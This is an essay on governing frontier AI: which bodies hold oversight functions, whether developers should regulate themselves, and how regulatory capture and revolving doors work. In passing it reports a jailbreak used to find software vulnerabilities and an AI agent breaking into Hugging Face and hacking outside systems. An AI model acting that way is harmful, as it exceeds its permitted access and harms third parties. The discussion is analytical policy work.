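# Who should oversee frontier AI, and how to keep developers from controlling their regulators

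## Who oversees frontier AI now, and what oversight involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a question about chemistry without being built for any one of those jobs. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A developer is a company that trains such models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of developers in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also lists concerns about these systems, including large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and a tendency to deceive the people who run them. Oversight means setting rules for developers, testing and inspecting them, deciding what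 they may do, and punishing breaches.

"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have tried several more precise definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, known as training compute. An amendment to the bill added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Training compute soon proved to be a weak test of capability. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its ability to working longer on each question, and o1-mini, a smaller version that could beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the compute threshold. They would prefer a test based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

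Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly survey, describes an Illinois law and a draft federal bill that both target developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois adds a compute threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, uses a different test. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Choosing the definition is itself part of regulation, since a company that can influence the threshold may be able to avoid being covered. When the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot see whether that has happened.

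### Six functions

Oversight is easier to think about as six jobs, because different bodies can do them and in practice do. People who argue over whether government or industry should regulate AI tend to treat oversight as a single job.

Oversight requires rules. Legislatures write some of them, but much of the detail is in technical standards, codes of practice and the developers' own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. If a law requires developers to publish a framework but lets them set the thresholds, they write all the rules except the requirement to publish.

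Testing means finding out what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers need access to the model, preferably before its public release, and sometimes to a version without its safeguards.

An inspector studies the company, including things that matter for safety but that no test of a model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two examples: how a developer guards its secret algorithms, and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Another example came in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An inspector with the right to read internal documents and question staff could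 have found those warnings, which would not show up in tests of the model.

Permission is the power to stop a release or have a model withdrawn afterwards. The American federal government has no formal licensing system for AI. Under the June order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department still forced a withdrawal by using an export control order. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the export order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* dates the directive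 to 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, and its end to 30 June.

While that order was still in effect, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners, but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default". The United States therefore does have a permission function, which it improvised from a power over exports and from requests that a company would find hard to refuse.

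Punishment covers fines, lawsuits and orders to change course, and maximum fines vary widely. Illinois allows civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers and much less for the largest. The European Union allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

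Finally, somebody has to review whether the regulator did its job and whose interests it served. Courts, legislatures, public auditors and journalists share this work, and they can easily fail at it when they cannot see what the regulator is doing. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of its hacking tests for frontier models. More than five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that officials had still not released the framework. Without the text, a citizen or a rival company cannot judge whether the tests are strict or whether officials apply them evenly.

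### Who holds each function in December 2026

The table lists the main body for each function and whether its power is binding or voluntary. "None" means no power specific to frontier AI, though ordinary criminal, consumer and contract law applies everywhere.

| Function | US federal | US states | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | White House, by executive order; voluntary for developers | Legislatures of California, New York and Illinois; binding (the last two from January 2027) | EU legislators, through the AI Act; binding. Code of practice; voluntary | Government guidance; voluntary | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries; binding |
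| Testing models | CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and the NSA; voluntary | Developers themselves | Developers, with evaluation by the AI Office where needed; binding | AI Security Institute (AISI); voluntary | Developers' own security assessments, which officials check; binding |
| Inspecting the company | None | Private auditors in Illinois, from 2028; binding | AI Office, which can demand documents and source code; binding | None | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries; binding |
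| Permitting or stopping a release | No licence; Commerce Department through export controls; binding when used | None | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled; binding | None | Registration before a public launch; binding |
| Punishing breaches | None | State attorneys general; binding | Commission, through fines; binding | None | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries; binding |
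| Reviewing the overseer | Congress and the courts; court rulings binding | State legislatures and the courts; court rulings binding | European Parliament and Court of Justice; court rulings binding | Parliament and the courts; court rulings binding | Communist Party and State Council, internally; binding |

The US federal government has shown that it can halt a model, the most drastic step an overseer can take, but it has no standing power designed for frontier AI to demand the documents that would show whether a halt is justified. It relies on developers to volunteer them, though how voluntary this is remains debatable. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. OpenAI's compliance over GPT-5.6 fits that reading.

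Europe's powers are broad and recent. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office's regulation and compliance team had 34 people when those powers began. Britain, by contrast, has a capable testing institute that gets access to models by agreement. China's oversight is almost entirely binding, but the measures behind it, which date from 2023, apply to AI services for the Chinese public and deal in large part with content. They largely exclude models that developers use only internally.

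### Knowledge and money in the same hands

All six functions depend on information, and the developer has most of it. Its staff know how they trained the model, how it behaved in internal tests, what went wrong and what the next, unreleased model can do. Governments start out knowing much less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write of a "dearth of technical expertise" in the public sector. An agency that wants this knowledge must either hire from the same small pool of specialists as the developers or learn from the developers directly.

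The Fable 5 affair illustrates this dependence. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that let users search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed its seriousness, saying that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models already did. Anthropic then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, after which Lutnick announced that officials had analysed and approved the model. The government may well have been right to step in, but Amazon reportedly found the flaw, and Anthropic helped build the fix that ended the restriction it was under.

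That problem is harder to manage because developers have a great deal riding on the answer. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and by the end of that day the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In September, Basu notes, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A rule that cut Anthropic's first-day value by 1 percent would cost its shareholders about $17.5 billion, nearly six thousand times the maximum Illinois penalty for one violation. Even if everyone at a company is honest, sums like these affect which risks it studies first, how it reads an ambiguous test result and how hard it fights a proposed rule.

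Developers' financial stake gives them an interest in favourable rules, which may be lax or demanding depending on who else has to follow them. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published proposals for outside scrutiny of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares the three proposals, reports critics' worry that large developers already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process requires, while start-ups do not. A strict rule can therefore financially benefit a company that can afford to comply with it.

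### Two meanings of "stake"

Anthropic's prospectus for future shareholders leaked in September. In it, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The "stakes" in AI can therefore mean either financial interests or risks to humanity.

A financial stake is the money a person or organization gains or loses from how AI is regulated. Exposure is the harm someone may suffer if oversight fails. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where programmers share AI models. Hugging Face was exposed to OpenAI's decisions about testing and containment, regardless of what it stood to gain from OpenAI's success. A hospital and its patients are exposed to a developer's decisions in the same way if an attacker uses the developer's model to help break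 into the hospital's network.

Financial stakes differ from exposure to harm because investors choose to buy in, can sell, and can lose no more than the price of their shares. People who are only exposed did not choose the risk, and their losses have no such limit. Many people have both kinds of stake. A developer's engineer may own shares and would also be exposed to any catastrophe, and a government can be exposed on its citizens' behalf while hoping for a financial return. OpenAI has reportedly considered giving the US government 5 percent of the company. The claim that developers "have the most at stake" is therefore plausible for money but much weaker for exposure, since a disaster on the scale that the prospectus describes would reach people who never bought a share or used a model.

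Proposals for overseeing frontier AI differ mainly in which of these parties gets which function. The arrangements in use or under discussion are:

- Developers oversee themselves, through safety frameworks and pledges such as the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026.
- An industry-funded body writes and enforces the rules while a government agency supervises it, as happens with American stockbrokers.
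- Private auditors, whom the developers hire, check each company's safety practices.
- A public agency sends its own inspectors and can compel answers.
- A public regulator leaves much of the testing to the developer's staff, or depends on the developer for access.
- A government oversees companies while also being their customer, promoter or part-owner.
- Courts, states, the public and other countries act as a check on whoever holds the main role.

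## Whether building AI or having most at stake gives a right to regulate it

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, President Trump gave reporters a reason to expect the companies that signed it to keep their word: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He predicted that the firms would end up "policing each other". The first remark summarizes one argument for leaving authority with the companies that build frontier AI, that they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Other arguments appeal to the builders' knowledge, speed and ownership of the models.

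### What builders can claim

The argument from expertise runs as follows:

1. Developers understand frontier models better than anyone else does.
2. Those who understand a technology best should decide the rules for it.
3. Therefore developers should decide the rules for frontier AI.

The first premise is largely true. The second is an instance of what David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, calls the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what should be done, but it does not follow that those people may rule.

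Expertise can give someone authority only with a further premise. Estlund proposed one in a 2006 debate in the online journal Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was more willing to give economic experts power over voters' choices. Estlund argued that a claim to expertise justifies authority only if reasonable citizens generally could accept it, and that reasonable citizens can doubt that economists or college graduates deserve extra votes. In another post, *On Bosses*, he allowed that some bosses may be legitimate. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy to defend it.

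Caplan's reply is strongest on questions whose answers experts can check, such as whether a model can break into a given network. But much of regulation involves choosing which risks people should have to live with, such as whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious attack in exchange for faster drug research. Training a model doesn't teach anyone how to make that choice. Even where decisions should rest on knowledge, the argument favours experts, who need not work for developers. A government tester or a university researcher with enough access could have the necessary knowledge without owning shares in a developer.

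Speed is a better argument for letting developers regulate AI, though a limited one. A developer can withdraw a model in hours, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Speed is a good reason to let developers stop their own models without asking anyone, but it doesn't justify letting them overrule an outsider who wants a model stopped, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release.

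Developers' ownership of their models does not rule out interference by outsiders, because no legal system lets owners do whatever they like with their property. A haulage company cannot set the speed limit because it owns a lorry, and under an old common-law maxim, owners must use their property without injuring other people's. Ownership does support a claim to fair treatment. When the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could reasonably ask for reasons, a hearing and a route to court, whether or not it had any right to make the decision itself.

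### What shareholders stand to lose

Trump's argument covers investors as well as managers. It holds that owners will make sure their company is careful because they lose money when it causes a disaster. The argument is sound for many harms. For example, a developer whose model leaks customers' files will lose customers, and shareholders will press its managers to fix the problem.

The argument is weaker when the harm falls on third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face lowers OpenAI's value only if a court, a regulator or OpenAI's own customers penalize it. The argument fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets, because under limited liability shareholders do not owe their company's debts.

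Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is thinking of releasing a model early. The release has a 99 percent chance of going well and earning an extra $2 billion, and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If it causes the damage, the company gives the victims everything it has, and they bear the other $900 billion.

| Result, in billions of dollars | Shareholders | Victims | Everyone together |
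|---|---|---|---|
| Release goes well (99 percent) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Accident (1 percent) | −100 | −900 | −1,000 |
| Average, weighted by probability | +0.98 | −9 | −8.02 |

On average, the release costs society about $8 billion but gains the shareholders almost $1 billion, so they could favour it without being reckless or dishonest. If the company could pay the full $1 trillion, the shareholders would face the same average loss as society and would want the model held back.

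Even the largest developers might be unable to pay for the damage in this example. Anthropic's first-day valuation exceeded it, but that valuation depends on the profits investors expect, and a disaster would destroy much of it just as the claims arrived. Money also can't compensate the people who died. Compulsory insurance could make developers face more of the cost in advance, although insurers can pay only so much too.

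A pension fund with shares across the whole economy has more reason for caution than a founder whose wealth is in a single firm, because the fund would lose money if one company's model damaged other businesses. But the fund still has little financial reason to consider harm to people who own and buy almost nothing.

Having rivals police each other does not solve this problem either. A company may gain by exposing a competitor's lapse, but it has the same limited liability and is in the same race to develop AI. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that this race drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

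### Judging one's own case

A developer stands to profit from deciding that its own model is safe enough to sell. This conflict of interest would remain even if the developer had perfect knowledge and enough money to pay for any accident. "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause," James Madison wrote in *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution. He argued that a man's interest would bias his judgment and might corrupt his integrity, and that groups were even less fit to be both judge and party. By Madison's reasoning, somebody other than the developer should decide whether the model is safe enough.

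Madison also observed that many acts of legislation are themselves rulings on the rights of large groups, made by legislators who have interests in them, which makes the principle harder to apply. Applied strictly, it would disqualify everyone from regulating AI, since citizens hope for cures and fear for their jobs, and a government may be buying models for its army. Distrust of government as a judge is one reason to look for a body outside it. The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

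Madison accepted that people with interests at stake would legislate, but he wanted a republic so large, with so many competing interests, that no single one could easily dominate. The principle therefore supports a narrower rule, that a party with a large, direct interest in a particular ruling should not make it. A citizen who votes on a general law is one of millions and has to live under the result, whereas a developer that approves its own model decides its own case alone.

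### The claim of people exposed to harm

People who neither build AI nor invest in it can appeal to the all-affected principle, the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In their introduction to a volume of essays on the principle, Archon Fung and Sean Gray contrast it with the usual view of democracy, in which authority belongs to the citizens of a fixed territory. The difference matters for AI because a decision in California to release a model can affect patients in a Nigerian hospital, who cannot vote in American elections.

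Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that who is affected by a vote depends on what the voters choose, and so on who the voters are. If voters allow a dangerous model, the people it harms are affected and should have had a vote, but if voters block it, those people go unharmed. The list of eligible voters therefore can't be settled before the vote. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which on important questions means nearly everyone in the world. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argued that democracy should have limits even in an ideal world, but that they should restrict what people may vote on rather than how many people may vote.

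It is also unclear how much each person's say should count. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that weights each vote by how strongly the decision affects the voter compared with other people. Applied to AI, such a rule could make financial stakes count again. An engineer with $20 million in shares may have more at stake in a release than a patient it puts at slight risk, unless survival counts for far more than wealth.

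Angell and Huseby also consider a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which people could divide among decisions as they liked. Developers' employees could then use all of theirs on AI, while most people would have other priorities. In October 2026, only 21 percent of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, while 61 percent included inflation and the cost of living, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

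A more practical objection is that the public does not know enough to decide. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83 percent with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Very few Americans could assess a test of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

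That is a good argument against holding a referendum on each model, but using it against public authority assumes that expertise entitles people to power, an inference Estlund rejected. A patient who cannot read a scan still decides whether to have the operation, once a doctor has explained the odds. The public can likewise decide, through its representatives, how much risk to accept, and leave specialists to measure it.

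### Advice, vote and veto

This division of labour leads to a middle position in which developers supply evidence but do not decide. This position depends on separating advice, votes and vetoes. A company that gives advice has a right to be heard, but the regulator may reject its advice. A company with a vote shares in the decision, and one with a veto can block it alone.

Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to seek their advice, and a reason to require them to give it. Under the middle position, a developer would have to hand over test results, report incidents and open its models to outside testers. It could comment on draft rules, stop its own models at any time and ask a court to overturn an unlawful order, but it would have no seat on the body that sets danger thresholds or approves releases.

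The White House Accord comes close to the reverse, since each company makes the final decisions and can reject its outside auditor's advice. According to NPR, each company promises "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of its own board to evaluate the auditors' reports.

Developers can reply, correctly, that officials who do not have to take their advice will sometimes ignore it when it is right, and will delay useful models for bad reasons. Giving developers a vote would reduce these mistakes, but only by making them judges in their own case.

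However, a formal rule against giving developers votes or vetoes is not enough. If officials need a developer's consent to test its model, the developer can veto the test by refusing. If officials cannot interpret the results themselves, they will have to accept the developer's interpretation, and its advice will have at least as much influence as a vote. The middle position therefore requires a regulator with the power to compel evidence and the staff to check it.

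### Whom Americans trust

Polls show that the doubts on which Estlund's argument depends are widespread, though they cannot establish who has a right to regulate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3 percent of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent some, 29 percent not so much and 45 percent none. Eighty-six percent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the sample was 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 points.

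In June, during the dispute over Fable 5, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults more pointedly who should in general have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies, and 35 percent were not sure (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). On the Anthropic case itself, Verasight asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

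Many people seem to want the government, rather than the companies, to have power over AI even when they distrust whoever is in office. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February, Democrats had gone from less to more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Even so, 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans would give the government the final say, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

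The answers also depend on the options people are given. Verasight asked people to choose between the government and the companies for the final say. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked people between 1 and 5 October to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry were chosen by 48 percent, a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration by 33 percent, and AI companies and an international organization by 21 percent each. Another 17 percent trusted none of those listed.

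Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, found a similar preference for shared control. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked a multinational or public-private partnership. The question was about running AI systems, though, and someone could want a partnership to run them and a public agency to police it.

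The term "independent experts" also doesn't specify an institution, and Navigator's respondents did not have to decide who would appoint, pay or dismiss the experts. All of these polls questioned only Americans, who by Goodin's reasoning are a small minority of the people entitled to a say.

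## How regulators come to serve the companies they regulate

A regulator that can compel evidence and block releases makes decisions worth billions of dollars to a few companies, so those companies have a strong incentive to influence it. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry, or another interest group, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen without anyone breaking the law, and sometimes without the officials noticing.

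### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

The best-known account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the quotas that then limited American oil imports. By his figures, they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer who opened a refinery. An industry therefore prefers rules that keep rivals out, and only a government can enforce such rules.

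Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why voters put up with this. The $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. A voter who spent a week fighting the quotas would have lost more in wages than she could save, and her neighbours would have got the same saving without helping. An oil company with tens of millions of dollars at stake could afford a full-time lobbyist, and a few large companies could agree to share the expense.

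Politicians face the same incentives. Stigler imagined a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries. Each industry would work to elect somebody more obliging, while the voters who mildly dislike all ten favours would barely notice the refusals. Frontier AI fits this pattern well because there are only a few developers and the public has more pressing worries.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, states set lower weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were short and the competition was therefore fiercest. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. His tests of which occupations won licensing laws produced much weaker results, with more than half of the statistical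 relationships too weak to distinguish from chance. An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Many industries are subject to rules they opposed, which Stigler called exceptions.

### The price of an official's silence

Stigler wrote mostly about legislation and said little about what happens inside an agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991) models an agency's dealings with a firm and Congress. The firm knows its production costs but Congress does not, so Congress overpays an efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient. The agency sometimes discovers the true costs. It can then show Congress the proof or pretend it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. If it keeps quiet, the firm keeps the overpayment.

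The simplest version of their condition needs three quantities. Let R be what the firm loses if the official reports, so that the firm will spend up to R to prevent it. Favours are an inefficient way to pay people. A bribe may land both sides in prison, a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than to the restaurant, and an official who cares about public service will want a great deal before betraying it. Suppose that, for all these reasons, the firm must spend 1 + c for each unit of benefit the official receives. The most it can offer her is then R/(1 + c). If w is her reward for reporting, such as a bonus or a promotion, silence pays unless

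w ≥ R/(1 + c).

Suppose a government tester finds that a new frontier model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Her report would delay the release and cost the developer $2 billion.

| What the developer must spend to give the tester $1 of benefit | Reward needed to make reporting pay |
|---|---|
| $10 | $200 million |
| $100 | $20 million |
| $1,000 | $2 million |
| $10,000 | $200,000 |

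Even in the third row, the reward is more than almost any civil servant earns in ten years. An honest tester may still refuse it, since for them c may be practically infinite. But no plausible bonus can match what a developer has at stake, so a government has to rely on making favours harder to deliver or on lowering R.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress should lower R. In their model it leaves the efficient firm less to gain from its secret, and accepts higher prices and weaker incentives to cut costs in return. A regulator of AI could do something similar by approving releases in stages, so that one bad report costs the developer a few weeks rather than a whole launch. It could also have several people test the model independently. If four testers each hold the proof, the developer has to silence all of them, and the reward each one needs falls to a quarter of the figure in the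 table. (This extension is not in the original model.)

In the model's solution, Congress adjusts the rules and rewards so that nobody pays a bribe. The public bears the cost of those adjustments, so a country without bribery scandals may still be paying for the threat of capture.

The model also casts doubt on Madison's hope that competing interests will hold each other in check. Laffont and Tirole consider a polluting firm and the people who live near it. Both gain when the agency keeps Congress ignorant. The firm continues to be overpaid, and its neighbours suffer less pollution because an ignorant Congress orders less production. Giving the neighbours more influence raises the firm's profit. This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. If it can, the neighbours' influence may well hurt the firm.

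Laffont and Tirole had a monopoly's costs and prices in mind. They assumed that Congress itself serves the public, which they admitted was an oversimplification. They also assumed that the official knows the truth and chooses whether to tell it.

### Capture without bribery

An official who depends on the company for information may never learn the truth. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that capture often grows out of ordinary dealings between regulators and firms. He writes that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firm's expertise. An agency can run its own tests at great expense or read the developer's analysis for free. If it relies mostly on that analysis, it will come to share the developer's view of which risks to test for and what counts as a pass, even if everyone involved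 is honest.

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in an essay on the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as similar to themselves, people of high status and people they know socially. A government tester who studied with a developer's safety researchers, reads the same papers and meets them at the same conferences may give their reassurances more weight than a stranger's warning. Officials also want to avoid public criticism, and Laffont and Tirole list refraining from it among the favours an industry can offer an agency.

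Researchers have studied future jobs more than any other favour that companies offer regulators. Hiring former officials is usually legal, and the company doesn't have to promise anything, because officials can see whom it has hired before.

### Officials who move to industry

An official who hopes for a job in industry might go easy on possible employers, or she might work harder to show them how good she is. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, looked for both effects at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting filed between 1990 and 2007. Nearly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms.

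The researchers judged a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Lawyers who went on to firms that specialize in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Moving from the middle of the specialization scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency.

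However, the study covers only cases that the SEC filed, so it would not include a lawyer who helped a future employer's client by dropping an investigation. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, called the work creative but thought its limitations too great to support meaningful conclusions.

Research has found leniency among other officials who later took private-sector jobs. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that companies won significantly more patents from examiners whom they went on to hire, and that these extra patents were of lower quality. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) found that federal prosecutors who left for private practice had treated corporate defendants more gently than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving large law firms.

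Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) provide the broadest evidence in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*. Federal law bars senior employees from contacting their old agency on its business for a year after they leave, but only if their pay exceeds a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Using records of 22 million employees, the researchers found salaries bunched just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that about half the staff in those agencies accept $6,400 less in pay to avoid the restriction. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the bunching there began only in 2014. Once the restriction applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside prospects had shrunk, increased enforcement. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between people who leave and people who stay, who may differ in other ways.

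However, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found contrary evidence among the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who worked in the private sector both before and after leading an agency issued more rules and enforced them more strictly than the others.

Visibility may be part of the explanation. An agency head's record and a large fine are both public, but few outsiders can tell when an examiner should have refused a patent. The prosecutors don't fit this pattern neatly, because their case outcomes are also public. The type of employer probably matters too. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is aggressive, so it has little reason to hold toughness against a job applicant. A company that applies for patents wants them granted, so it may have more reason to do so.

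In both respects, AI testers look more like patent examiners than like SEC lawyers. Much of their work is interpreting ambiguous results out of public view, and many of the best-paid jobs for people with their skills are at the companies whose models they test. Government staff already commonly move into the industry. The Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the practice, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration staff who went to AI companies. The count does not show that any of them did the industry favours while in office.

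Officials can also be useful to companies after they leave government. When the SEC questions a company's filings, companies that use former SEC lawyers have about 32 percent lower odds of having to amend them, according to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The effect came from lawyers who had left the agency recently, which suggests that their contacts mattered.

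Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the one-year waiting period to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent, because staff could still keep their pay below the threshold. They also estimate that doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient officials would halve leniency, but would reduce the supply of people willing to work for the government by 4.1 percent. That would make hiring harder for an agency that already struggles to recruit AI specialists.

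### Rules that shut out rivals, and rules that disappear

Duchin and colleagues treat the stricter record of agency heads as evidence against capture. But an industry can also gain from extra rules, as in most of Stigler's examples. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

Useful safety rules can have a similar effect. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, softened Stigler's thesis along these lines. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. Peltzman argued that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but drove out many small ones. Neither example shows that the public would be better off without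 the rules.

Companies can also use capture to get rules removed, weakened or left unenforced, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". When capture adds rules, rivals lose business and customers pay higher prices. Corrosive capture harms the people the rules would have protected. An AI developer might press for elaborate certification that start-ups cannot afford, or for no outside testing at all. Cutting back regulation would help in the first case, but in the second it would give the developer what it wanted.

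Exempting small companies addresses the first problem more precisely. Large developers would find it hard to keep out start-ups with a law that covers only companies with large revenues, as the Illinois law does, though such a law could still burden a growing rival that is about to cross the revenue threshold.

### How to show that capture has happened

Since both more rules and fewer can be signs of capture, it is easy to see capture everywhere. Carpenter and David Moss, a Harvard economist and historian, proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Somebody who alleges capture should:

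1. say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

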